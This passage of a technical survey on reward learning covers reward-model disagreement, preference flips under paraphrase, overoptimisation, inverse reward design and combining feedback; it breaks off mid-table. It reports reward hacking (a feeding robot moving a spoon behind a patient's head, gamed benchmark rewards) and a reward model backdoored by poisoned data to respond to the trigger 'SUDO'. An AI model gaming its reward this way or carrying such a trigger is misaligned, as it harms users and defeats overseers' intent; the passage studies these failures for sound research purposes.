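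On new comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size matched the human label 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top picks markedly lower than that model did, so near-ties don't fully explain the disagreement. The training comparisons determined how accurate the models would be on similar data, but did not determine what they would reward elsewhere.

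Starting models from different companies differ in more systematic ways. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The language models showed the same difference before any training on preferences.

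To test whether more comparisons would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and a gap remained between each of them and a third model, Qwen. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original network. Most of these tests used one-word answers, so they show the direction of the difference more clearly than its effect on full answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found large differences in overall accuracy when it changed only the starting model.

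### Rewordings that flip a preference

If a reward model relies on incidental features of the wording, changing those features should change its rankings even when the meaning stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this. It defines a reward model as unstable on a pair of answers if the model scores the better one higher, but some change reverses the scores without altering either answer's content or which one people would prefer.

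The study's researchers looked for such alterations in three ways:

- **Paraphrases.** They found the five positions in each answer with the most influence on the score and had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking flipped.
- **Appended phrases.** They added a warning, such as that the response might be harmful or misleading, to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one.
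- **A trigger word.** They inserted "SUDO" into prompts for a reward model whose training data another team had deliberately poisoned so that it would respond to this word.

In three unpoisoned reward models, paraphrases flipped 38% to 53% of the correct rankings on a harmlessness dataset and 60% to 64% on a truthfulness dataset. Appended phrases flipped 33% to 76% on the harmlessness dataset and 72% to 99% on the truthfulness dataset. In the poisoned model, the trigger word flipped more than 92% of the correct rankings on both datasets.

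These rates don't measure how often an ordinary rewording changes a ranking, because the researchers searched for alterations that would. They also counted only pairs that the model had first ranked correctly. The three models ranked just 53% to 64% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 14% to 28% of the truthfulness pairs, so many of the correct rankings may have been narrow. The paraphrases are better evidence of instability than the appended phrases. An appended warning gives readers a reason to trust an answer less, so people might not keep their original ranking either.

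The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to detect the altered pairs. This is a network that converts the thousands of numbers inside another network into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Each feature is meant to represent one recognisable thing, whereas the original numbers mix many together. The researchers computed how much each feature differed between the two answers in a pair and trained a small classifier to recognise pairs in which an alteration had flipped the ranking.

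They also tried two ways of repairing the rankings. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that the alterations activate most. Residual correction learns a number from the features and adds it to the reward model's score. The table shows the results for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on the harmlessness data. "Unseen" means they tested the method on paraphrases by a different language model, or on phrases with different wording.

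| | Paraphrases | Appended phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings flipped | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Detection accuracy, original internal numbers | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Detection accuracy, sparse features | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Detection accuracy, sparse features, unseen | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Flipped rankings repaired by feature steering | 29.5% | 25.2% |
| Flipped rankings repaired by residual correction | 20.5% | 81.3% |
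| Flipped rankings repaired by residual correction, unseen | 17.8% | 68.7% |
| Unaltered rankings still correct after residual correction | 93.8% | 96.1% |

Detection worked much better than repair. Most rankings flipped by paraphrases stayed wrong, and the drop from 94.6% to 72.5% suggests that the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style. A control experiment on the poisoned model casts more doubt on the repair. Suppressing 200 random features fixed 34.8% of the paraphrased pairs, almost as many as the 35.4% fixed by suppressing the selected features. Feature steering can also damage a model. Steering against paraphrases lowered another Skywork model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.0% to 59.6%, while residual correction left it unchanged.

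### What happens when a policy optimises the learned reward

The errors so far concern how a reward model scores given answers. They become more serious when a policy searches for whatever scores highest. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could measure how well the resulting policies did.

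| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the example trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the learned reward tracked the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth when it should have tracked the distance between them. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour 277 points on average and gave a policy trained on the true reward only 124, so the policy's training was not at fault.

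Fluri and colleagues proved that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. For example, a third route through the garden crosses the vegetable beds and is worth −30 to the owner, while the path is still worth −6. Only 1 in 1,000 trips in the training data takes this third route. The learned reward is exactly right about every other trip but gives this one −5, so its average error is only 0.025. But −5 is now the highest score available, so a robot that optimises the learned reward always crosses the vegetable beds, the route with the least training data, and its regret is 24.

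The same arithmetic shows when low error is enough. If every route makes up at least a share q of the data, then

regret ≤ average error / q

The regret can't exceed the error on the chosen route plus the error on the best one. Those two errors add at least q times their sum to the average error, so the regret is at most the average error divided by q. In the example, that limit is 0.025 / 0.001 = 25. If every route had made up at least a tenth of the data, the same average error would have limited the regret to 0.25. Language models can write so many different answers that nearly all of them are missing from any dataset, so q is practically zero and the limit is too large to be useful.

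The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy near familiar behaviour, but it works only if it is strong enough. The best policy under the penalty gives each route a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / c), where c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot starts out taking the path 999 times in 1,000 and the vegetable route once, and the vegetable route scores 1 point higher. With c at 1, the robot ends up taking the vegetable route about 3 times in 1,000. With c at 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. A high c also discourages rare routes that really are better. Another approach is to lower the scores of options that the data give little information about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where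 a policy trained on such pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the damage grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

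gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone.

Later work extended these results in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't cure it and may have made it worse. Aouad and colleagues took up a question that Gao and colleagues had left without a clean answer, namely how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their formula makes the gain roughly proportional to

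square root of min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, and the expected best of N draws grows only with the square root of log N. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so however hard the policy searches, it can do no better than pick the best of these. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

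More data therefore helps only slowly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, increases the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold scores across nearly all the tests. For the smallest proxy, a gain proportional to log M itself fitted almost as well, so the tests don't establish the exact shape of the relationship. The theory also assumes that the quality of one answer carries no information about another's, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. The judge in the experiments was again a large reward model, so the formula still needs to be tested on human preferences.

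### What ensembles can and cannot detect

If reward models trained on the same data disagree about an unfamiliar answer, their scores for it may be unreliable. An ensemble combines the scores of several models, for example by averaging them or by subtracting a penalty when they differ widely. The scores must first be comparable. Under Bradley-Terry training, all of a model's scores for a prompt can shift by any constant without changing the loss, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the scores for each pair towards zero.

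*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, starting each from the same network and adjusting only the part that produces the final score. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and in the Bradley-Terry model a score difference of 2 turns an even choice into an 88% preference. Some of the variance may come from constants that can be added to a model's scores without changing its preferences.

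Ensembles do improve results. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests on summaries, a single large reward model picked the best of several candidates, and its pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A still larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged which summary won, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases where further training made the answers worse.

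Comparing the members of an ensemble does not reveal errors that they all share. Training against an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the source, although the summaries people preferred in the data were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. In a test with a helpful assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

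Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that members of an ensemble tend to disagree on close calls, but can all extrapolate the same pattern far from the training data. Five reward models that have each learned to score longer answers somewhat higher may disagree about two 200-word answers and still all give a rambling 2,000-word answer a high score. Using different pretraining seeds makes the members more varied, but the training data still lacks comparisons between long bad answers and short good ones. To provide them, people would have to judge the kind of answers the optimised policy now writes, which raises the separate problem of choosing what to ask them.

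## How should a learner interpret a reward function that a designer wrote?

The owner could write the robot's reward function herself instead of comparing routes. Suppose she subtracts 1 for each step and 2 for each cell of grass, tries this in her garden, and sees the robot take the path, as she wanted. She then lends the robot to her sister, whose garden has a pond. The reward function has no penalty for ponds, so the robot drives into the water whenever that is the shortest way.

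Most reinforcement learning systems treat the written reward function as the definition of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating it as evidence about the goal, and interpreting it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The paper calls the written function the proxy, and the function that captures what the designer wants the true reward. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy.

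### From a proxy to a posterior

IRD assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the standard of the true reward. This fits how many engineers work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed teams that had published driving systems about their reward design, and all eight that replied had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them. A reward function made this way reflects behaviour the designers saw and accepted, and may mean little in situations they never tried.

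The formula is the Boltzmann choice model again, with reward functions as the options:

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) = exp(beta × V) / Z

V is the expected true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour that the proxy produces. Beta now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z is the sum of exp(beta × V) over every proxy she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

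P(true reward | proxy, training environment) is proportional to P(true reward) × exp(beta × V) / Z

Suppose the owner's true g is equally likely under the prior to be 0.5, 2 or 3, and she can write any of these numbers. Beta is 1, and the robot follows its reward function perfectly. The robot crosses the lawn if she writes 0.5 and takes the path if she writes 2 or 3. If her true g is 2, the path is worth −6 and the lawn −8, so she writes 2 with probability exp(−6) / (2 × exp(−6) + exp(−8)), or 0.47.

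| True g | Path return | Lawn return | Probability of writing 2 | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6 | −5 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 2 | −6 | −8 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −6 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The designer wrote 2, but the learner ends up giving slightly more weight to 3. Either number would make the robot take the path in her garden, so her choice of 2 is evidence only that she wanted the robot to take the path.

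Suppose the true reward also includes a penalty p for each cell of pond. Her garden has no pond, so p doesn't affect the returns in the table, and she is equally likely to write 2 whatever p is. If p and g are independent in the prior, the posterior on p is therefore the same as the prior on p. The written function implies a pond penalty of zero, but the robot has learned only about grass from it.

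### Why the posterior is hard to compute

In this example, exp(beta × V) is the same for all three values of g, so all the information comes from Z. But Z is hard to compute. It has one term for each proxy the designer could have written, and finding each term requires solving a full planning problem to work out how a robot would behave under that proxy. With continuous weights there are infinitely many terms, and their sum differs for each candidate true reward.

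Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of proxies, plans for each one, and adds up only those terms. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z ≈ (sum over trajectories of exp(true return))^beta

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the proxy, then infers a reward as if it had watched beta demonstrations of that behaviour. The more skilful the designer, the more demonstrations the robot assumes. In the garden, with beta at 1, the weights are 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46, the same as when the robot saw the owner choose the path once.

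### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. Under the true reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

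In the side-effect condition, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava. Training included no lava, so every weight on lava led to the same behaviour there, and the posterior on that weight equalled the prior, as with the pond.

The reward-hacking condition gave the robot two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target. In training the sensors always agreed, so only the sum of their weights affected behaviour. A proxy with a weight of 1 on the first sensor's target indicator and 0 on the second's was equivalent to one with 0.5 on each. In the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, so a robot that relied on the wrong one would head for the lava.

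The last condition hid the terrain type. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell and had no indicator for lava. The averages and spread of these numbers depended on the terrain. The designer's intended values were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version of the proxy came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The other classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and then looked up its value.

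The robot that used IRD entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, in the two simple conditions and with the regression proxy. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which could only label lava as one of the three terrains it was trained on. When a map had several lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target. IRD also had to approximate the classifier's sharp categories with a reward that was linear in the raw numbers.

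No people wrote rewards for this experiment, and the proxies in the simple conditions were random. The only comparison was with the literal robot, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the posterior and how much from the cautious way the robot used it. The posterior alone might not have helped at all in the side-effect condition. If the prior on the lava weight is centred on zero, the posterior is too, and a robot that planned with the average would treat lava as harmless.

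### Planning for the worst case

The Lavaland robot sampled reward functions from the posterior and looked for the trajectory with the highest worst-case return across them. A large penalty for lava in even one sampled function therefore counted against crossing it. This is only one way to act on an uncertain goal.

A problem with worst-case planning is that adding an arbitrary constant to one reward function can change the robot's choice without changing how that function ranks the options. Suppose the robot has sampled two reward functions, A and B. Under A the path is worth 10 and the lawn 6, and under B the path is worth 2 and the lawn 3. The worst case is 2 for the path and 3 for the lawn, so the robot crosses the lawn. Subtracting 10 from both of A's values makes the path worth 0 and the lawn −4 under A. The worst case is then 0 for the path and −4 for the lawn, so the robot takes the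 path.

The remedy is a reference point, something that must have the same value under every sampled reward function. If the path is worth 0 under both functions, the lawn is worth −4 under A and 1 under B, and the robot takes the path. If the lawn is worth 0 under both, the path is worth 4 under A and −1 under B, and the robot crosses the lawn. In each case the robot keeps to the reference option unless the alternative has a higher value under every sampled function, so the choice of reference point sets the robot's default behaviour.

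Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the reference point is its starting state, and to do what it would have done in training if the reference point is the average features of its training behaviour. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available. The training reference worked best, probably because the test maps usually contained a route similar to those in training. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

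They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole trajectory. A small sample is likely to include one reward function that penalises lava and another that penalises some other hazard, but it may not include one that penalises both. They made these comparisons on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions before the main experiment, so the main results for those conditions come from a planner they had already selected for doing well in them.

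### What the model of the designer leaves out

IRD can't find a true reward that its prior excludes, and the Lavaland robot considered only linear functions of the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such functions would fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell. On that scale, grey is halfway between black and white. If the owner gives black soil and white gravel a value of 1 each, a linear function must also give grey cement a 1, even if the cement is wet and she would hate tracks in it.

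The model of the designer's errors is also simple. It assumes that serious mistakes are rare and independent, but a designer can repeat a mistake, and a proxy can fail even in the environment it was written for. Suppose the owner minds the grass but types 0.5 by accident. With the same prior and beta as before, the robot gives a g of 0.5 a weight of 0.89. Raising beta to 5 brings that weight close to 1, because a higher beta means the robot treats her as better at writing rewards.

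Proxy rewards in benchmarks can fail this way too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the standard rewards for walking and crawling in a benchmark for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place scored about as well. A learner that applied IRD to these rewards could take the hopping as evidence of what the designers wanted.

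*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops the assumption that the proxy works in training. One of its examples is a traffic controller that maximises average speed by letting cars block the on-ramps. The method keeps the written function and adds a learned correction. It trains a policy on the current function, collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and updates the correction to fit those preferences.

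If the proxy reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the correction could raise the better one's reward or lower the worse one's. The method favours lowering the worse one's, because reward hacking usually exploits something the designer scored too high. It is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A program generated the preferences from a known reward, so the result provides little evidence about how well people would make the comparisons.

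### Asking the designer to choose between proxies

Another drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. If the sister's garden had a new paved short cut, the robot would avoid it for the same reason it avoids the pond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to be for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way for the learner to question the designer. The learner offers her a small set of proxy reward functions, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. The learner then updates its posterior over the true reward function with the inverse reward design (IRD) formula and chooses the next set.

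In a version of their flight-booking example, Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight.

| Flight | Price | Stop | Overnight | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Yes | Yes | 14 |
| B | 7 | No | Yes | 10 |
| C | 8 | Yes | No | 13 |

Alice writes a proxy that counts the price and adds 5 for a stop. It correctly selects B, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. Later her agent chooses between an overnight flight for 5 dollars and a daytime flight for 7, both nonstop, and books the overnight one. Ordinary IRD would not determine which of the two she prefers, because B is the best of the original three flights for any overnight penalty below 6, and the later choice depends on whether the penalty is above 2.

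Active IRD could offer Alice two proxies that both ignore stops. One counts only the price and selects A. The other also adds 3 for an overnight flight and selects C. Alice prefers C to A, and since both flights have a stop, she must be willing to pay more than 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight. The comparison reveals this even though she would never have chosen either flight. Asking a designer to pick the best of four proxies has 4 possible answers, while comparing the proxies in pairs can reveal any of 24 rankings.

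The learner asks the designer to choose from the set of proxy reward functions that it expects to be most informative. This is a set where it can't predict her choice but expects her to be sure of it. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Small sets of randomly chosen proxies led to lower regret in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions, and actively chosen sets did better still. On the first question, larger sets were more informative.

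In another test, the true reward was quadratic, so features could interact, but the questions used only linear proxies. A learner that allowed for quadratic rewards did well, but one that assumed a linear reward became confident and still had high regret. Assuming that the true reward is linear is therefore a bigger problem than asking linear questions.

The designer in these tests was a program that made errors exactly as the learner assumed, so results with human designers may be worse. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) adds that active IRD assumes expert knowledge of the reward's components. Active IRD also solves only part of the problem of unfamiliar things. Overnight flights were available in the original choice but did not affect which flight was best. If a feature is missing from the training environment, as lava was, all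 proxies behave alike with respect to it, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no question about them can reveal its weight. The designer has to consider an environment that contains the feature.

### One reward for each environment

Writing a single reward function for several environments is frustrating, because a change that corrects the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the learner treats each one as evidence about a common true reward by multiplying their IRD likelihoods. The owner could write one function for her own garden, leaving out ponds, and another for a garden with a pond and no grass. The robot would learn about g from the first and about p from the second.

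Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them. They tested 30 people in a grid world and 60 people who adjusted a simulated robot arm's distance from a person, a vase and a table. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

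The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five, the designer still had to balance every feature at once, and with only two, the task was easy with either method. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Environments in which few reward functions produced the right behaviour were harder to design for but led to lower regret, because a designer who succeeded had ruled out more alternatives.

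The grid-world study also tested IRD on rewards that people had written. When a participant wrote a single reward for all environments, regret was lower if the learner treated that reward as evidence than if it took the reward literally, though separate rewards for each environment still did better. The learner planned with the average of the posterior, so the improvement didn't depend on worst-case planning. The Lavaland experiment could not show this. But participants were copying a route that the researchers showed them, while real designers also have to decide what they want.

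In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot helps choose the environments by looking for the one where the designer's next reward function should reveal most about the true one. In a simplified driving task with 14 robotics experts, rewards designed this way led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed on random environments or on the most crowded ones. In some of the most useful environments the robot proposed, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. The near misses broke none of the researchers' formal rules, but the experts rated the behaviour as poor.

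This method could have shown the owner a pond before her sister did, but only if the simulator contained ponds. According to He and Dragan, it works best when the development environments include all the situations the robot will meet. It can therefore find overlooked combinations of known things more easily than things nobody thought to model.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write many reward functions, usually as Python code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which also uses the abbreviation IRD, describes the usual procedure. A model proposes several functions, and the system trains a policy on each, keeps the best function and has the model revise it. In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

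Such systems generally select a reward by its results and then optimise it as though it were the goal. Little work from 2025 and 2026 infers the user's intention from a model-written reward, as IRD would. But some of these systems already ask people to choose between the behaviours that different rewards produce. Each choice resembles an active IRD question, and a learner could use it to update a posterior. When a system instead chooses the reward by benchmark score, the choice is evidence of what scores well more than of what the user wants. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

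A model-written reward may also be weak evidence of what the user asked for. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model extremely detailed descriptions of the true reward in three tasks: setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and driving on a highway. Its reward functions often ranked trajectories no more accurately than functions it wrote without any description of the reward. The same kind of written specification was more useful when a model used it to compare imagined outcomes and the learner then fitted a reward to those comparisons.

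Other recent methods make some use of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measure uncertainty in reward code written by a language model, and use it to guide the search for a better reward function. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) is closer to IRD. A language model judges which of two reward functions better serves a written aim, such as focusing on young mothers with low incomes, and training treats its judgements as noisy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, much as the Lavaland robot planned for a set of sampled rewards. But this method builds the set from an assumed correlation with the true reward, while IRD derives it from the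 environment the designer had in mind.

Ordinary instructions need the same kind of interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to how a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that not all of them are, since the speaker could easily have said "all". Current language models are good at filling gaps from context. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed incomplete instructions from a speaker who relied on context. GPT chose the reading that the context suggested 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. Another speaker meant her words literally, and feedback indicated that the contextual reading was probably wrong. With her, GPT's rate fell to 79% and Gemini's to 70%, while Claude's stayed at 92.4%.

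## How can different kinds of feedback be combined?

The owner of the garden might write a reward function, choose between two routes and press the robot's stop button. To learn from all these signals together, the robot has to weigh them on a common scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every signal as a choice the person made from a set of options. They call such a signal a reward-rational choice because they assume she picks roughly the option her reward function favours.

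### Options and groundings

The learner needs to know the choice set, which is the set of options the person had, and a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The mapping is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. For example, pressing stop maps to the trajectory in which the robot halts and stays where it is.

The Boltzmann model then gives the likelihood of any signal:

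P(signal | r) = exp(beta × r(behaviour for this signal)) / sum over all options of exp(beta × r(behaviour for that option))

If an option maps to several possible trajectories, r is their average reward. The table shows how Jeon and colleagues define the two parts for eight kinds of signal.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
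| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's trajectory, bent to pass through the new position |
| Stop | Press the button or do nothing | Halting for the rest of the time, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | All trajectories that obey it, with equal probability |
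| Praise or scolding | Praise or scold | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |
| State of the surroundings | Every state they could be in | What people may have done to leave them that way |
| Written reward | Every reward function she could have written | What the robot does with it in training |

The last row is inverse reward design. The entry for scolding is based on experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations, so a scolding means only that the robot did worse than expected. A robot can learn from the state of its surroundings because people have already acted there. If a carpet beside a paved path is pristine, the robot can infer that people avoid walking on it, even though it never saw them do so.

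Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using the Boltzmann formula. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many probability rules fit that description, and the Boltzmann model is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no other assumption. This makes it a sensible default when little is known about the teacher. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower beta. If two routes differ by 2, a teacher with a beta of 1 picks the worse one 12% of the time and loses 0.24 on average.

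### From options to likelihoods

For a comparison, the sum has two terms, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

For a demonstration, the sum covers every trajectory the person could have shown, so one demonstration rejects many alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If the person compares two routes that both end at the goal, the robot learns nothing about the goal from her answer. If she demonstrates a route to the goal, the robot learns that she wants it to get there, because she could have stopped short.

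The sum is also hard to compute, since 4 actions and 20 steps give about a trillion action sequences. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) criticises reward-rational choice for this and treats feedback as orderings of behaviour instead. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the Boltzmann model but apply it to each action in turn. They note that when chance affects the outcome, a person can't choose a whole trajectory in advance.

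A correction changes the robot's position at one moment, but the person usually wants the motion just before and after it to change too. If she pushes a robot arm away from a vase, she also wants it to keep its distance as it approaches and leaves. The grounding function therefore maps the correction to the trajectory closest to the original that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new position. It measures closeness so that the push spreads smoothly over the neighbouring moments.

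The result depends heavily on which other pushes the learner considers. Suppose the robot is about to cross the lawn. The owner can leave it alone (−4 − 2g), nudge it onto a route with 5 steps and one cell of grass (−5 − g), or push it all the way to the path (−6). She nudges it. The table gives the probability of the nudge with a beta of 1, first for a learner that considers all three options and then for one that considers only the nudge and leaving the robot alone.

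| g | Nudge, out of three options | Nudge, out of two options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With three options, the nudge is evidence for a low g, because an owner who minded more would have pushed the robot off the grass altogether, but with two options it is evidence for a high g. Both versions are in use, and Jeon and colleagues treat the two-option version as a separate kind of feedback called improvement. They warn that a learner can't observe an implicit choice set and may get it wrong. The formula also leaves out the effort of pushing, although they say it could include it.

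Pressing stop is a choice between halting and carrying on:

P(stop | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (r(halting) − r(carrying on))))

Ghosal and colleagues use a different choice set. The person sees the robot's whole planned trajectory and chooses when it should end, so a late stop is also evidence that the earlier part was acceptable.

### What else could she have said?

Instructions also need careful interpretation. If the owner says "keep off the lawn", the robot could obey by taking the path or by staying in the shed, and the literal meaning of the instruction doesn't show which the owner would prefer.

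Suppose the robot is unsure how much she wants the tools. If she needs them, staying in the shed is worth −10, and if she doesn't, it is worth −2. The path is worth −6 either way. "Keep off the lawn" maps to the path and the shed with equal probability, so its average value is −8 if she needs the tools and −4 if she doesn't. She could also have said "stay in the shed", which is worth −10 or −2. With a beta of 1, she says "keep off the lawn" with probability 0.88 if she needs the tools and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the robot hears "keep off the lawn", it can infer that she probably wants the tools delivered, because otherwise she would probably have told it to stay in the shed.

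Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula for instructions is equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model. But the inference depends on which alternatives are on the list. If the robot adds "take the path", the probability of "keep off the lawn" is 0.12 in both cases, and the instruction no longer indicates whether she wants the tools. Under the model, an owner who needed them would usually have given the more precise instruction, but real speakers often don't bother to.

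### Multiplying the evidence

Once each signal has a likelihood, the learner can combine them by multiplication:

P(all signals | r) = P(signal 1 | r) × P(signal 2 | r) × …

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding function and beta. Beta can differ between factors because a person may be more reliable when she compares routes than when she pushes a heavy robot.

In the garden, the owner's choice of the path left weights of 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46 on the three values of g. Suppose the robot later sets off across the lawn, and she presses stop before it reaches the grass. Halting is worth −5 whatever g is, with −1 for the step already taken and −4 for the undelivered tools. Carrying on would have been worth −5, −8 or −10, depending on g. With a beta of 1, the weights change as follows.

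| g | Halting minus carrying on | Probability of pressing stop | Weight before | Weight after |
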